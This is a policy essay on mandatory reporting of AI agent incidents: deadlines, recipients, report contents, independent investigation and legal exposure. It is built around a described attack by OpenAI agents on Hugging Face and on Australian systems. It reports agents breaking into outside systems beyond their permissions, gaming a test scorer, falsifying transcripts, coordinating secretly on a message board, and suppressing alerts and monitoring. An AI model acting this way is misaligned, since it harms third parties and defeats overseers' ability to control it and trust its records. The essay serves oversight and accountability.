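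Small deployers need a lighter duty, because almost any business can now use an agent and some of the mistakes are trivial. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check the price. Regulators don't need to know about that purchase, or even about the salon's lost records, though the salon needs to know about the records. For events like these, a small deployer should have to tell the people affected and the company that supplied the agent. People tend to complain to the supplier anyway. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent.

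A deployer of any size should still report directly if its agent breaks into another organisation's system or seriously injures someone, because the developer may never find out if the deployer runs the model on its own computers. The calculation above leaves out deployers, and nobody has a good estimate of how many reports they would add.

Accidents involving agents from several companies are harder to cover with a reporting rule. Fernández Ashman and colleagues point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes. Under the crash order, a vehicle is involved in a crash if it contributed to another vehicle's collision, even without touching anything. A similar rule for agents would require every company whose agent contributed to an accident to report it, and the regulator could then link the reports. But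 a company may not know that its agent contributed, because it may see only ordinary transactions in its own logs. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to the company responsible, which would help victims and regulators find companies that hadn't realised they were involved.

### Individual reports and periodic counts

Most of these difficulties point towards a two-tier system, with individual reports for serious events and lighter reporting for the rest. A supporter of a federal incident database, cited in the Bloomberg Government article, suggested mandatory reports of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, with voluntary reports of near misses and operational failures. Her mandatory tier is too narrow, because it would leave out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It should also include unauthorised access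 to outside systems and cases where agents take control of the developer's own systems.

Leaving the second tier voluntary also risks low participation. The US railway regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme modelled on aviation's, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. Some later withdrew because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

A compulsory count would be less work for companies than thousands of separate reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the companies that look hardest for problems don't suffer for it. A developer might report that its agents completed 40 million runs in a quarter and set off 600 alerts, of which 350 came from deliberate tests, 240 proved harmless and 10 were still under investigation. If ten developers each submitted a count every quarter and the regulator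 spent 20 hours on each, the regulator would need 800 hours a year, compared with 33,000 to screen every safeguard failure individually. Screening the counts and the individual reports of harm and unauthorised access would still take less than one full-time employee.

However, a quarterly count can hide the most important event. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have been one of several hundred alerts counted in a return that might not have reached the regulator until after the attack on Hugging Face. Developers should therefore have to briefly describe any new kind of failure, and the regulator should be able to ask for the record behind any number.

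Counts would also have the main flaw of the crash data, because a developer with better monitoring would report more alerts. The number of runs would serve the same purpose as the mileage figures that NHTSA lacks, but it would not correct for differences in monitoring. The counts would therefore be more useful for following one company over time than for ranking companies. Developers should have to file even when the count is zero, although NHTSA dropped that requirement for crashes. A crash usually leaves a damaged car and a witness, but people outside the company may never notice an agent's intrusion, so a signed statement that nothing happened is worth having.

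## Who should be told, and how soon?

A single deadline would not suit every recipient. The owner of a server that an agent has just broken into may need to change a password that afternoon, while a regulator can wait three months for a count of routine alerts.

Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a freight company's booking server during a test. It gets in through a flaw in file-transfer software that several hundred other businesses use, and it copies an administrator's password. The developer finds out on a Monday morning.

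### What each recipient can do with the news

The freight company can change the password, close the flaw and save its logs before the system deletes them. To start, it needs to know only which server the agent entered, roughly when, and whom to call. But it may not know that anything is wrong. At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might not have been discovered without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

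The national cyber agency can warn the other businesses that use the software and can look for signs that someone else has exploited the flaw. It needs the name of the software and the technical traces, but it can wait for an explanation of the agent's behaviour.

The AI regulator can ask whether the developer has stopped the test, though it can't repair the server. A few days' delay in telling the regulator usually does little harm if the test has stopped, but can matter a great deal otherwise. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests three days after its agents knocked the internal software store offline, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days after that.

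Other developers can check whether their own test environments have the same weakness without knowing the name of the freight company, or even of the developer involved. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests anonymising some reports to protect the reporting company's reputation, and doing so here would withhold little that the recipients need. A short message can be enough to start a search, since Anthropic found its first three intrusions within three days of OpenAI's announcement. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that information can miss the people who need it when no one has the job of receiving it, so somebody has to be responsible for reading the message.

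The developer's customers may be running agents built on the same model. They can restrict those agents until the developer explains the fault, but they need to know whether it lies in the model or in the test. Arnold and Llerena raised this point about the Hugging Face attack, asking how far the models involved differed from the public versions in their safeguards. (The freight company's own customers depend on the breach notification laws.)

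Investors need an estimate of lost business and legal costs to decide whether to hold the developer's shares, and that estimate takes longer to prepare than a warning about a password.

The public can judge the company and press for new laws, and some people can help work out what happened. Arnold and Llerena say that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the useful questions about Hugging Face in the first few days. The public mainly needs an account it can trust, so accuracy usually matters more than publishing a day or two sooner.

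| Recipient | Lost after a day | Lost after a month | Lost after a season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected third party | The stolen password still works | Other intruders may have used the flaw; some logs are gone | The chance to establish what the agent took |
| National cyber agency | Time to contain an attack that is still spreading | Other users of the software remain exposed | Its advice to the country leaves out a method already in use |
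| AI regulator | Little, if the agent has stopped | The developer may have resumed the same tests | Officials write rules without the case |
| Other developers | Usually little | Their own agents may repeat the failure | Months of further tests run with the same weakness |
| Developer's customers | Agents with the same fault keep their permissions | Customers may blame their own staff for damage | Customers renew contracts without knowing |
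| Investors | Some trade at the wrong price | More do | They may buy new shares without knowing |
| Public | Little | A journalist may tell the story first | Parliament may pass a law without the facts |

Even a delay of weeks can affect public decisions. California officials gave legislators their view of the Hugging Face attack before the public knew about the falsified logs.

Companies have begun to set their own deadlines. OpenAI pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). That is reasonable for telling the public but far too slow for telling the freight company. When the article appeared on 18 September, OpenAI had known about the Medicare access for five weeks and had not announced it, although it had already emailed Services Australia.

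In October, Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also said that month that developers must disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer reports. But a requirement to disclose "immediately" is of little use until someone decides which event starts the notification period.

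### When the clock starts

A rule can start the reporting period at the break-in, at an automated alert, when an employee realises what has happened, when the company confirms it, or when the company decides that it is material. In the Medicare case, the choice of starting point would move a 72-hour deadline from June to October or remove it altogether.

The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time, so a deadline counted from the break-in would have expired on 22 June, about seven weeks before the first known sign that anyone at OpenAI had noticed. A rule that puts a company in breach before it knows about an incident gives it a reason to stay silent afterwards. The date of the break-in is still worth recording because it lets a regulator see how long the company took to notice.

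The public accounts of the Medicare case mention no automated alert, so a disclosure deadline triggered by alerts might never have started. In other cases it would start too often, because deliberate tests set off many of OpenAI's alerts. If OpenAI had to notify an outsider about every alert, the company would have a reason to make its monitors less sensitive. It would be better for an alert to start a short deadline for a person to examine it, as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule does for severe alerts.

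OpenAI's security team had a record of the Medicare access by 12 August, so a 72-hour notice would have been due on 15 August. Starting the clock when an employee becomes aware of an incident is the best of the five options, provided that the law requires only a reasonable belief rather than certainty. The law should also count the knowledge of junior staff and contractors. Otherwise it would reward failures to pass on information, such as the one that left the leaders of OpenAI's response unaware of the agents' message board.

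Waiting for confirmation can be circular, because the proof may be in the victim's logs and the victim doesn't know to look. If confirmation means a finished investigation, the Medicare deadline could not have expired before October. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's statement of 28 September still described the results of its "review to date". Services Australia, by contrast, confirmed the flaw a day after it started testing for it.

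Materiality makes sense as a test only for disclosure to investors. An agent's reading of unpublished statistics on a foreign server would probably never have been material to OpenAI, so a disclosure deadline triggered by materiality would never have started.

### Should companies have to search old logs?

A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does nothing about a company that never looks. When someone does find an old incident, such as an intrusion from last spring, the regulator can probably wait for a monthly report, but the victim may still need to know urgently. The flaw in the Medicare portal, for example, was still there on 15 September, 88 days after the agent used it, and anyone else who discovered it in that time could have run commands on the server without a password. The law should therefore set the same deadline for telling the affected party however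 old the incident is.

Searching for incidents can be expensive. Information Age reports that by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. Two days of that cost as much as the maximum fine for a first violation of New York's reporting law. A company that thought only about fines would save money by not searching, and would also have fewer incidents to report.

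By the time of the hearing, OpenAI's search had led it to inform more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's search of its test runs was narrower and evidently much quicker, but it missed a January intrusion that turned up a few weeks later.

These results support a limited duty to look for incidents. A developer would have to monitor any training or test run that could reach outside systems, and search its past runs after an incident of its own or a published incident with a similar cause. It would also have to keep its logs for a minimum period, since it could otherwise avoid the search by deleting them. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, almost a year before Kwon testified, so a year seems practical for a large developer. The duty should not extend to reading every customer's logs, because that would expose a lot of private business, and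 customers that run the model on their own computers have the only copy of their logs.

### The Medicare dates under four deadlines

The table applies four time limits from existing laws to the Medicare access. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, the GDPR and New York's AI law allow 72 hours, California's AI law allows 15 days, and California's breach statute allows 30 days.

This only compares dates and is not a finding that any of these laws applied to the incident. "Late" means only that the email arrived after the date in the third column.

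| Limit | If it ran from the access (19 June) | If it ran from the internal record (12 August) | OpenAI's email of 10 September, compared with the August start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20 June | 13 August | 28 days late |
| 72 hours | 22 June | 15 August | 26 days late |
| 15 days | 4 July | 27 August | 14 days late |
| 30 days | 19 July | 11 September | 1 day early |

Kobie reported that Albanese said the company took "way too long" to reveal the breach. Yet the company's email would have met a 30-day limit with a day to spare. A month is too long to wait before telling someone whose server is still open to intruders.

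The tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but somebody may have recognised it earlier. If they did so on 10 August, the email would have missed the 30-day limit as well.

Even a 24-hour limit would have cut the delay by only a third, since Services Australia would have heard on day 55 instead of day 83.

### Early reports are often wrong

The Frontier Model Forum objects to short deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause or measured the damage. It expects such deadlines to produce unreliable reports or put unrealistic demands on the people writing them. Kwon gave a similar reason for OpenAI's silence in August, saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

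This has some merit. Filling in a form takes an engineer away from shutting down an agent, and a false alarm also takes up the recipient's time. Services Australia's analysts worked through the night of 14 September to check what OpenAI had told them. If a 24-hour rule led developers to report every suspicion, some organisations would lose nights of work to false alarms.

But the Medicare case is poor evidence that waiting improves accuracy. After at least 29 days, OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Eighteen days later, it said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. The correction mattered because an organisation that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them. Services Australia would have been better off with a warning in August that OpenAI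 did not yet know whether the model had accessed credentials.

Kwon drew much the same conclusion. He told the hearing that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

Staged reporting is the usual way to get both speed and accuracy. Arnold and Llerena propose that the law should require only a simple notice at first where rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident. The company would send a fuller report after resolving the incident, or sooner if officials asked for it. The first notice takes minutes to write and is unlikely to contain errors, because it makes no claim about causes.

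A weakness of their proposal is that the company would largely decide when it had resolved the incident. Fixed dates for later reports, which both NIS2 and the EU's Code of Practice have, would prevent a long wait. Arnold and Llerena also think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, may not need fast reporting. That is sensible for reports to a regulator but bad advice for notices to victims. A slow notice would have been bad for Hugging Face if it had not already detected the attack.

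In the freight case, the developer could phone the company on Monday afternoon and send the cyber agency a copy of the notice. The regulator could have a short report by Thursday. Other developers could learn within a week or two that a test environment had failed, and the full account could follow within a month.

A shorter deadline for telling the regulator would make sense only if someone there were ready to act on the report. American road-safety officials often weren't ready, which is partly why they dropped their one-day deadline for serious crashes. The Forum likewise says that being able to receive reports is no substitute for being able to respond to them.

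### Getting the notice to someone who will act

Information Age reports that OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, although Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock. If the email had gone there, someone could have started work on it that night.

A notice should therefore count as delivered only when a person at the receiving organization acknowledges it. If nobody does within a day, the sender should have to phone, and then ask the national cyber agency for help. Under this rule, OpenAI would have phoned Services Australia about half a day before its staff opened the email. That would have been a modest gain, but a conversation might also have shortened the 11 days Services Australia then took to ask for details.

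Each side needs a named contact. The developer should name someone who has access to the logs and can answer questions at any hour. Large organisations can register a security contact in advance, but a hair salon won't have one. An unexpected email saying that an AI agent has broken into the salon's booking system would also look like a scam. The national cyber agency could help by finding the right person to contact and confirming that the message is genuine.

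Governments also have to pass the news on internally. OpenAI's September statement listed activity at four Australian bodies, two federal and two belonging to the states of New South Wales and Victoria. The incidents varied in seriousness. At the federal statistics institute, the agents tried to bypass access controls but failed, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. Kwon said afterwards that OpenAI should use the right channels so that several parts of a government are told at the same time.

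A single portal could send each report to every agency that needs it. If a portal had forwarded OpenAI's email on arrival, the Australian Signals Directorate would have had it on 10 September instead of the 15th. A developer with an urgent message would benefit from having one place to send it, even if, as several European governments object, a portal leaves the differences between laws in place.

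The United States doesn't have such a portal for AI incidents yet. In October the White House task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to work out how AI companies should report incidents to the federal government, according to Hoefer. From January, developers may also owe reports to offices in three states. Ideally, one report would satisfy all of them.

Agencies also need permission to share what they receive. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing information about companies' internal use of AI, and point out that such information does little good if it stays in an agency in Illinois. They would let governments warn vulnerable companies directly. In the freight case, those companies are the other users of the file-transfer software.

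### When the victim is in another country

A report to the developer's home government may not help a foreign victim. If California's law had covered the Medicare access, OpenAI would have reported it to an emergency office in California, and the law would not have required that office to tell Australia.

The victim's government can pass its own law, as Australia plans to do, but may struggle to enforce it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. It adds that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The committee is now collecting evidence on a possible international convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20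 presidency in 2027.

Cyber agencies could cooperate sooner than that. The American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies already publish joint guidance on AI agents. If OpenAI had told an American agency on 13 August and that agency had told the Australian Signals Directorate the next day, the Directorate would have known 32 days earlier than it did. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share information with non-EU countries once confidentiality agreements are in place.

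Developers should still have to contact the victim directly, whatever country it is in, because messages between governments can be slow and some victims will be in countries whose governments do not cooperate with the developer's own.

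## What should a report contain, and who should check it?

The first notice to a victim can be a few sentences long, but the full report has to explain why the agent did what it did and whether other agents might do the same. Breach notices are a poor model for the full report because a hacked company isn't expected to know the hacker's instructions. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) proposed a standard set of components for mandatory reports on all kinds of AI incidents. Reports on incidents caused by agents need some additional facts, a few of which the EU's reporting template already covers.

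### A first notice and a full report

Take the freight company again. On Monday 8 June the developer discovers that its agent broke into the company's booking server on Saturday. Its first notice could read:

> At about 02:10 UTC on Saturday 6 June, an AI agent we were testing entered your booking server without permission. It got in through your file-transfer software and copied an administrator's password. Please change that password and save the server's logs from 5 June onwards. We stopped the agent at 09:20 today. We do not yet know whether it read your customers' bookings. Our duty engineer has our logs and will answer this number at any hour. The national cyber agency has a copy of this notice and can confirm it is genuine.

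A month later, the developer sends the regulator a full report. It describes the damage and the remedy, as any breach notice would, and also gives nine facts about the agent.

| Fact | What it tells the reader | In the freight report |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Whether agents already in use could do the same | An unreleased model; customers have an earlier version |
| Safeguards switched off | Whether the public version would have refused | The developer had turned off the filter that blocks hacking |
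| Instructions and incentives | Whether the task pushed the agent towards the break-in | Told to fetch a file from a mock server, and scored only on producing it; the file was missing |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent could reach | A command line, and a connection meant for one software library |
| Actions and recorded reasoning | What the agent did, and whether it recognised a real target | It noted that the server probably belonged to a real business, then went in |
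| Detection | How long such an agent can run unnoticed | Automated alert at 03:00 on Saturday; nobody read it until Monday |
| How it was stopped | Whether the developer can halt its own agents | An engineer ended the run in 30 minutes, but similar tests ran for two more hours |
| Earlier similar events | Whether this was a one-off | Two agents used the same connection in April; staff logged a network fault |
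| Remaining uncertainty | How far to rely on the rest | Twenty minutes of the log are missing |

Companies can easily leave an agent's instructions and incentives out of a report, yet these may explain the most about an incident. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, cannot be exploited in the way the task demands, according to Wijk and colleagues. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Much of what they did next was an attempt to fool this check, which OpenAI had not switched on. A regulator who knows this can ask other developers whether their tests contain impossible tasks.

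The recorded reasoning matters because a harmful action doesn't by itself show that a model is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, observes that when researchers have investigated worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations, such as Anthropic's models having been told they were in a simulation. The report should quote what the agent wrote just before the decisive step, because the developer's summary may make the agent's behaviour look better or worse than it was.

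A report should say both when the incident was detected and when it was stopped. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A report that gave only the detection time would make the response look much faster than it was.

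Unless rules specify what a report must contain, a company can omit even basic facts. Fortune reported that three days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had published the exact date it happened.

### Incomplete and falsified logs

Most of these facts come from the agent's logs, and for a large incident nobody can read them all. OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

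Even so, the records had gaps. Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because the virtual computers had reset themselves. They also did not include the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct it. OpenAI had also erased an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the software store that the agents had compromised. Replacing the store made sense for security, but it destroyed messages that might have shown what the agents were planning before the attack.

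Some of the surviving records were false. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command to print "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out subtler forgeries.

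Rein concludes that developers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record them as critical infrastructure. A report should therefore separate facts that rest only on the agent's transcript from facts that another record confirms. The freight company's server logs could confirm when the agent arrived and which files it opened, but not its reasoning. The agents at OpenAI, however, showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought.

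GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. The gaps at OpenAI suggest a list:

- complete transcripts, with a time for every action
- the instructions, the scoring method and the safeguard settings
- network records that the agent cannot alter
- alerts, and what staff wrote in response
- a copy of any compromised system, made before anyone wipes it
- the model itself

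American air-accident rules similarly require an airline to preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until investigators take charge of them, though it may move wreckage to rescue people or prevent further damage. An AI developer should likewise be free to shut an agent down at once, provided it copies the evidence before rebuilding the system. Keeping all this evidence for every run would be expensive, so the fullest records could be limited to tests that involve hacking or have any route to the internet.

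### Tracing an agent to its developer

OpenAI's agents ran much of the Hugging Face attack from a computer rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, so the network address pointed to someone who had nothing to do with the attack.

A developer could provide the more reliable attribution that GovAI recommends by signing its agents' web requests with a secret cryptographic key. Any website could then check the signature against a published key. The agents at OpenAI eventually invented something similar, after some of them had impersonated others on the message board. Signing would help with an agent that strays from its task but keeps using its normal connection. It fails when the agent moves to somebody else's computer, because requests sent from there are unsigned.

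A lookup service would cover more cases. Developers would keep a searchable record of the outside systems their agents had contacted, and a victim, or a cyber agency acting for it, could ask each developer whether its agents had contacted a particular server at a particular time. This would be practical because there are few leading developers. The service would do little about agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge.

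### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation is the best test so far of whether outsiders can check a developer's account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis.

OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August after they noted in their drafts that the data had gaps. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was the name of an agent. A successor that used the same name had directed hundreds of other agents.

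They also corrected the public account of the motive. In July, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Cotra, quoted by the newsletter Platformer, wrote that most of the agents were seeking information that would help them undermine the scorer. The motive affects the remedy, because locking away the answers would not have stopped them. Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human.

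The terms of the investigation left large gaps:

- It covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later.
- It had seven agreed questions, all about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope.
- The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.
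- OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one.

The investigators also never checked OpenAI's own technical report. The two reports came out on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

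The investigators had so much to read in six days that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent of the agents. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, contained errors that took them some time to catch, and was often written from the point of view of the agent it described. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. Having another company's model also read the material would reduce this risk, but it would give that company access to a competitor's confidential records.

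Critics complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI could redact the text and decline to invite the same people next time. The investigators conceded part of this, writing that they had worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders and that this had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions and said that OpenAI's staff had been forthcoming.

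The critics are right to question the investigation's independence, but the investigation was still useful because it provides good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI properly handled the warnings in May and June, which is the most important question for a disclosure duty.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of an outside review can vary. Anthropic could have vetoed a review of part of its August risk report, but it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In October the company gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic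 in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that fact, which at least warns readers. An investigator can evidently have wide access and still be unable to publish much, so a law would have to cover both access and publication.

### What air-accident investigators can do

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate a crash without the airline's permission. It can enter the site, take the wreckage and subpoena documents and witnesses. It also decides which questions to ask, and these often include whether the regulator did its job. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that the board could criticise the department's agencies.

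Airlines and manufacturers still take part because they know the aircraft best. Their engineers work under the board's direction, but the companies may not send lawyers. The board alone writes the conclusions. Major investigations usually take a year or more, and the board cannot order anyone to act on its recommendations.

Arnold and Llerena, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, say no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate AI incidents. To their knowledge, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. They concede that the attack was less severe than a plane crash.

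GovAI would require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. The developer would then have to produce a plan to fix the failures, and someone would check that it had done so. This check is a useful addition because the NTSB has to rely on persuasion to get its recommendations adopted.

### Access, cost and secrecy

METR set out what investigators need in late July, as its own work at OpenAI was about to start. The Decoder lists four kinds of access:

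- running the models involved, to see whether they repeat the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the test environments themselves
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data for similar events

METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data and retrain, to see which parts caused the behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But they could not run the main model or search its training data, so they could not say why the agents had learned to behave as they did.

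Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should work inside developers continuously, with an employee's access, because tests of a finished model could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. This is a good point, but Apollo has an interest in the answer because it has been preparing to become this kind of evaluator.

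Cost is the weakest objection. The computing for the six days cost $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day in October to search its old logs. A proper investigation would cost many times more, but that is still little for companies of this size, and a levy on large developers could pay for it.

The objection about secrecy is more serious, because an investigator with full access would see how a company trains its best models, which rivals or foreign governments would also like to see. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators could work on the developer's premises and take no copies away, as they did at OpenAI. Redactions could still protect training methods, but a government body should make the final decision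 on them after hearing the company's case.

Expertise will be hardest to find. The people who can interpret these logs mostly work for the developers or for a few small groups. METR investigates incidents, but it also evaluates new models, reviews risk reports and tests monitoring systems, and all of this work depends on good relations with the companies. A public investigator could borrow developers' engineers, as the NTSB borrows Boeing's, but it would need some experts of its own to know when a company was misleading it.

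It would also have to be selective, because a full investigation can take weeks or months, and in May 2026 METR published a list of 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions. METR suggests starting with narrower inquiries that quickly establish the basic facts. A full investigation could then be compulsory if an agent had seriously harmed someone, if many agents had attacked an outsider together, or if agents had falsified records that the developer relied on. The Hugging Face attack would have met two of these conditions.

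### Staff who talk to investigators

Investigators also depend on employees who feel free to answer them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

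Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs rules on confidential information, and an employee can break them for good or bad reasons. But colleagues who watched the dispute may well be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, whatever OpenAI intended.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers if their work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

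The act protects reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to address the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR. The protected subject matter is also narrow. If an OpenAI responder had told METR in late June that agents were using an unauthorised message board, the responder would have had to argue that the board pointed to a catastrophic risk. Even then, the act might not have protected the responder, because METR was the wrong recipient. Other employment laws might have helped, but few people would want to rely on them before speaking.

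Any law that creates an investigator should therefore let staff speak to it without a manager present, and forbid employers from punishing truthful answers. The investigator would have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the company would lose little. The company could still dismiss someone who passed its training methods to a competitor.

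## Does disclosure invite lawsuits, and should the law protect those who report?

A law that protects employees who talk to an investigator does not protect their employer, because the employees' answers may be quoted in a lawsuit against it. The company's own reports carry the same risk. In the freight example, the developer admitted in its full report that two agents had used the same connection in April, that staff had logged this as a network fault, and that nobody read Saturday's alert until Monday. A regulator needs those facts, but they would also help a lawyer suing the developer.

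### How a report becomes evidence

Suppose the freight company sues for the cost of the break-in. To prove negligence, it has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The April events are good evidence that the harm was foreseeable, and an American court would normally admit the report because a company can't exclude its own statements as hearsay. Federal evidence law does protect later repairs, so the freight company couldn't use the developer's new internet filter to prove that the old arrangements were negligent. But many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair.

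Regulators can start from the same document. Dempsey reports that the 15 state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI on 3 August based their suspicions on "facts already in the public record". OpenAI had published many of those facts itself in the previous two weeks.

A report can also make an earlier statement look false. If the developer had promised on its website that staff watched every test around the clock, the unread alert would be evidence that it had misled its customers.

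Finally, a company that shares a report may lose legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and documents prepared for expected litigation. Most American federal courts hold that once a company gives a privileged document to a government agency, it loses the privilege against everyone else. The developer might therefore have to give the freight company any analysis it had shown to a regulator.

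In California, a company now also takes a greater risk when it admits that an agent was its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI in September under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". OpenAI can still dispute other points, such as whether it acted "knowingly", as the computer crime law requires.

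### How far California relies on OpenAI's own words

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. The claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

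Much of the state's case repeats what OpenAI has disclosed.

| Allegation | Where the facts came from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI identified the agents |
| About 700 agents took part | Outside researchers whom OpenAI invited in |
| OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks | OpenAI's report of 26 August |
| Agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems | The same report |
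| Agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | An OpenAI report in October |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | OpenAI's answers to the attorney general |
| OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading | The company's earlier public statements, compared with the facts above |

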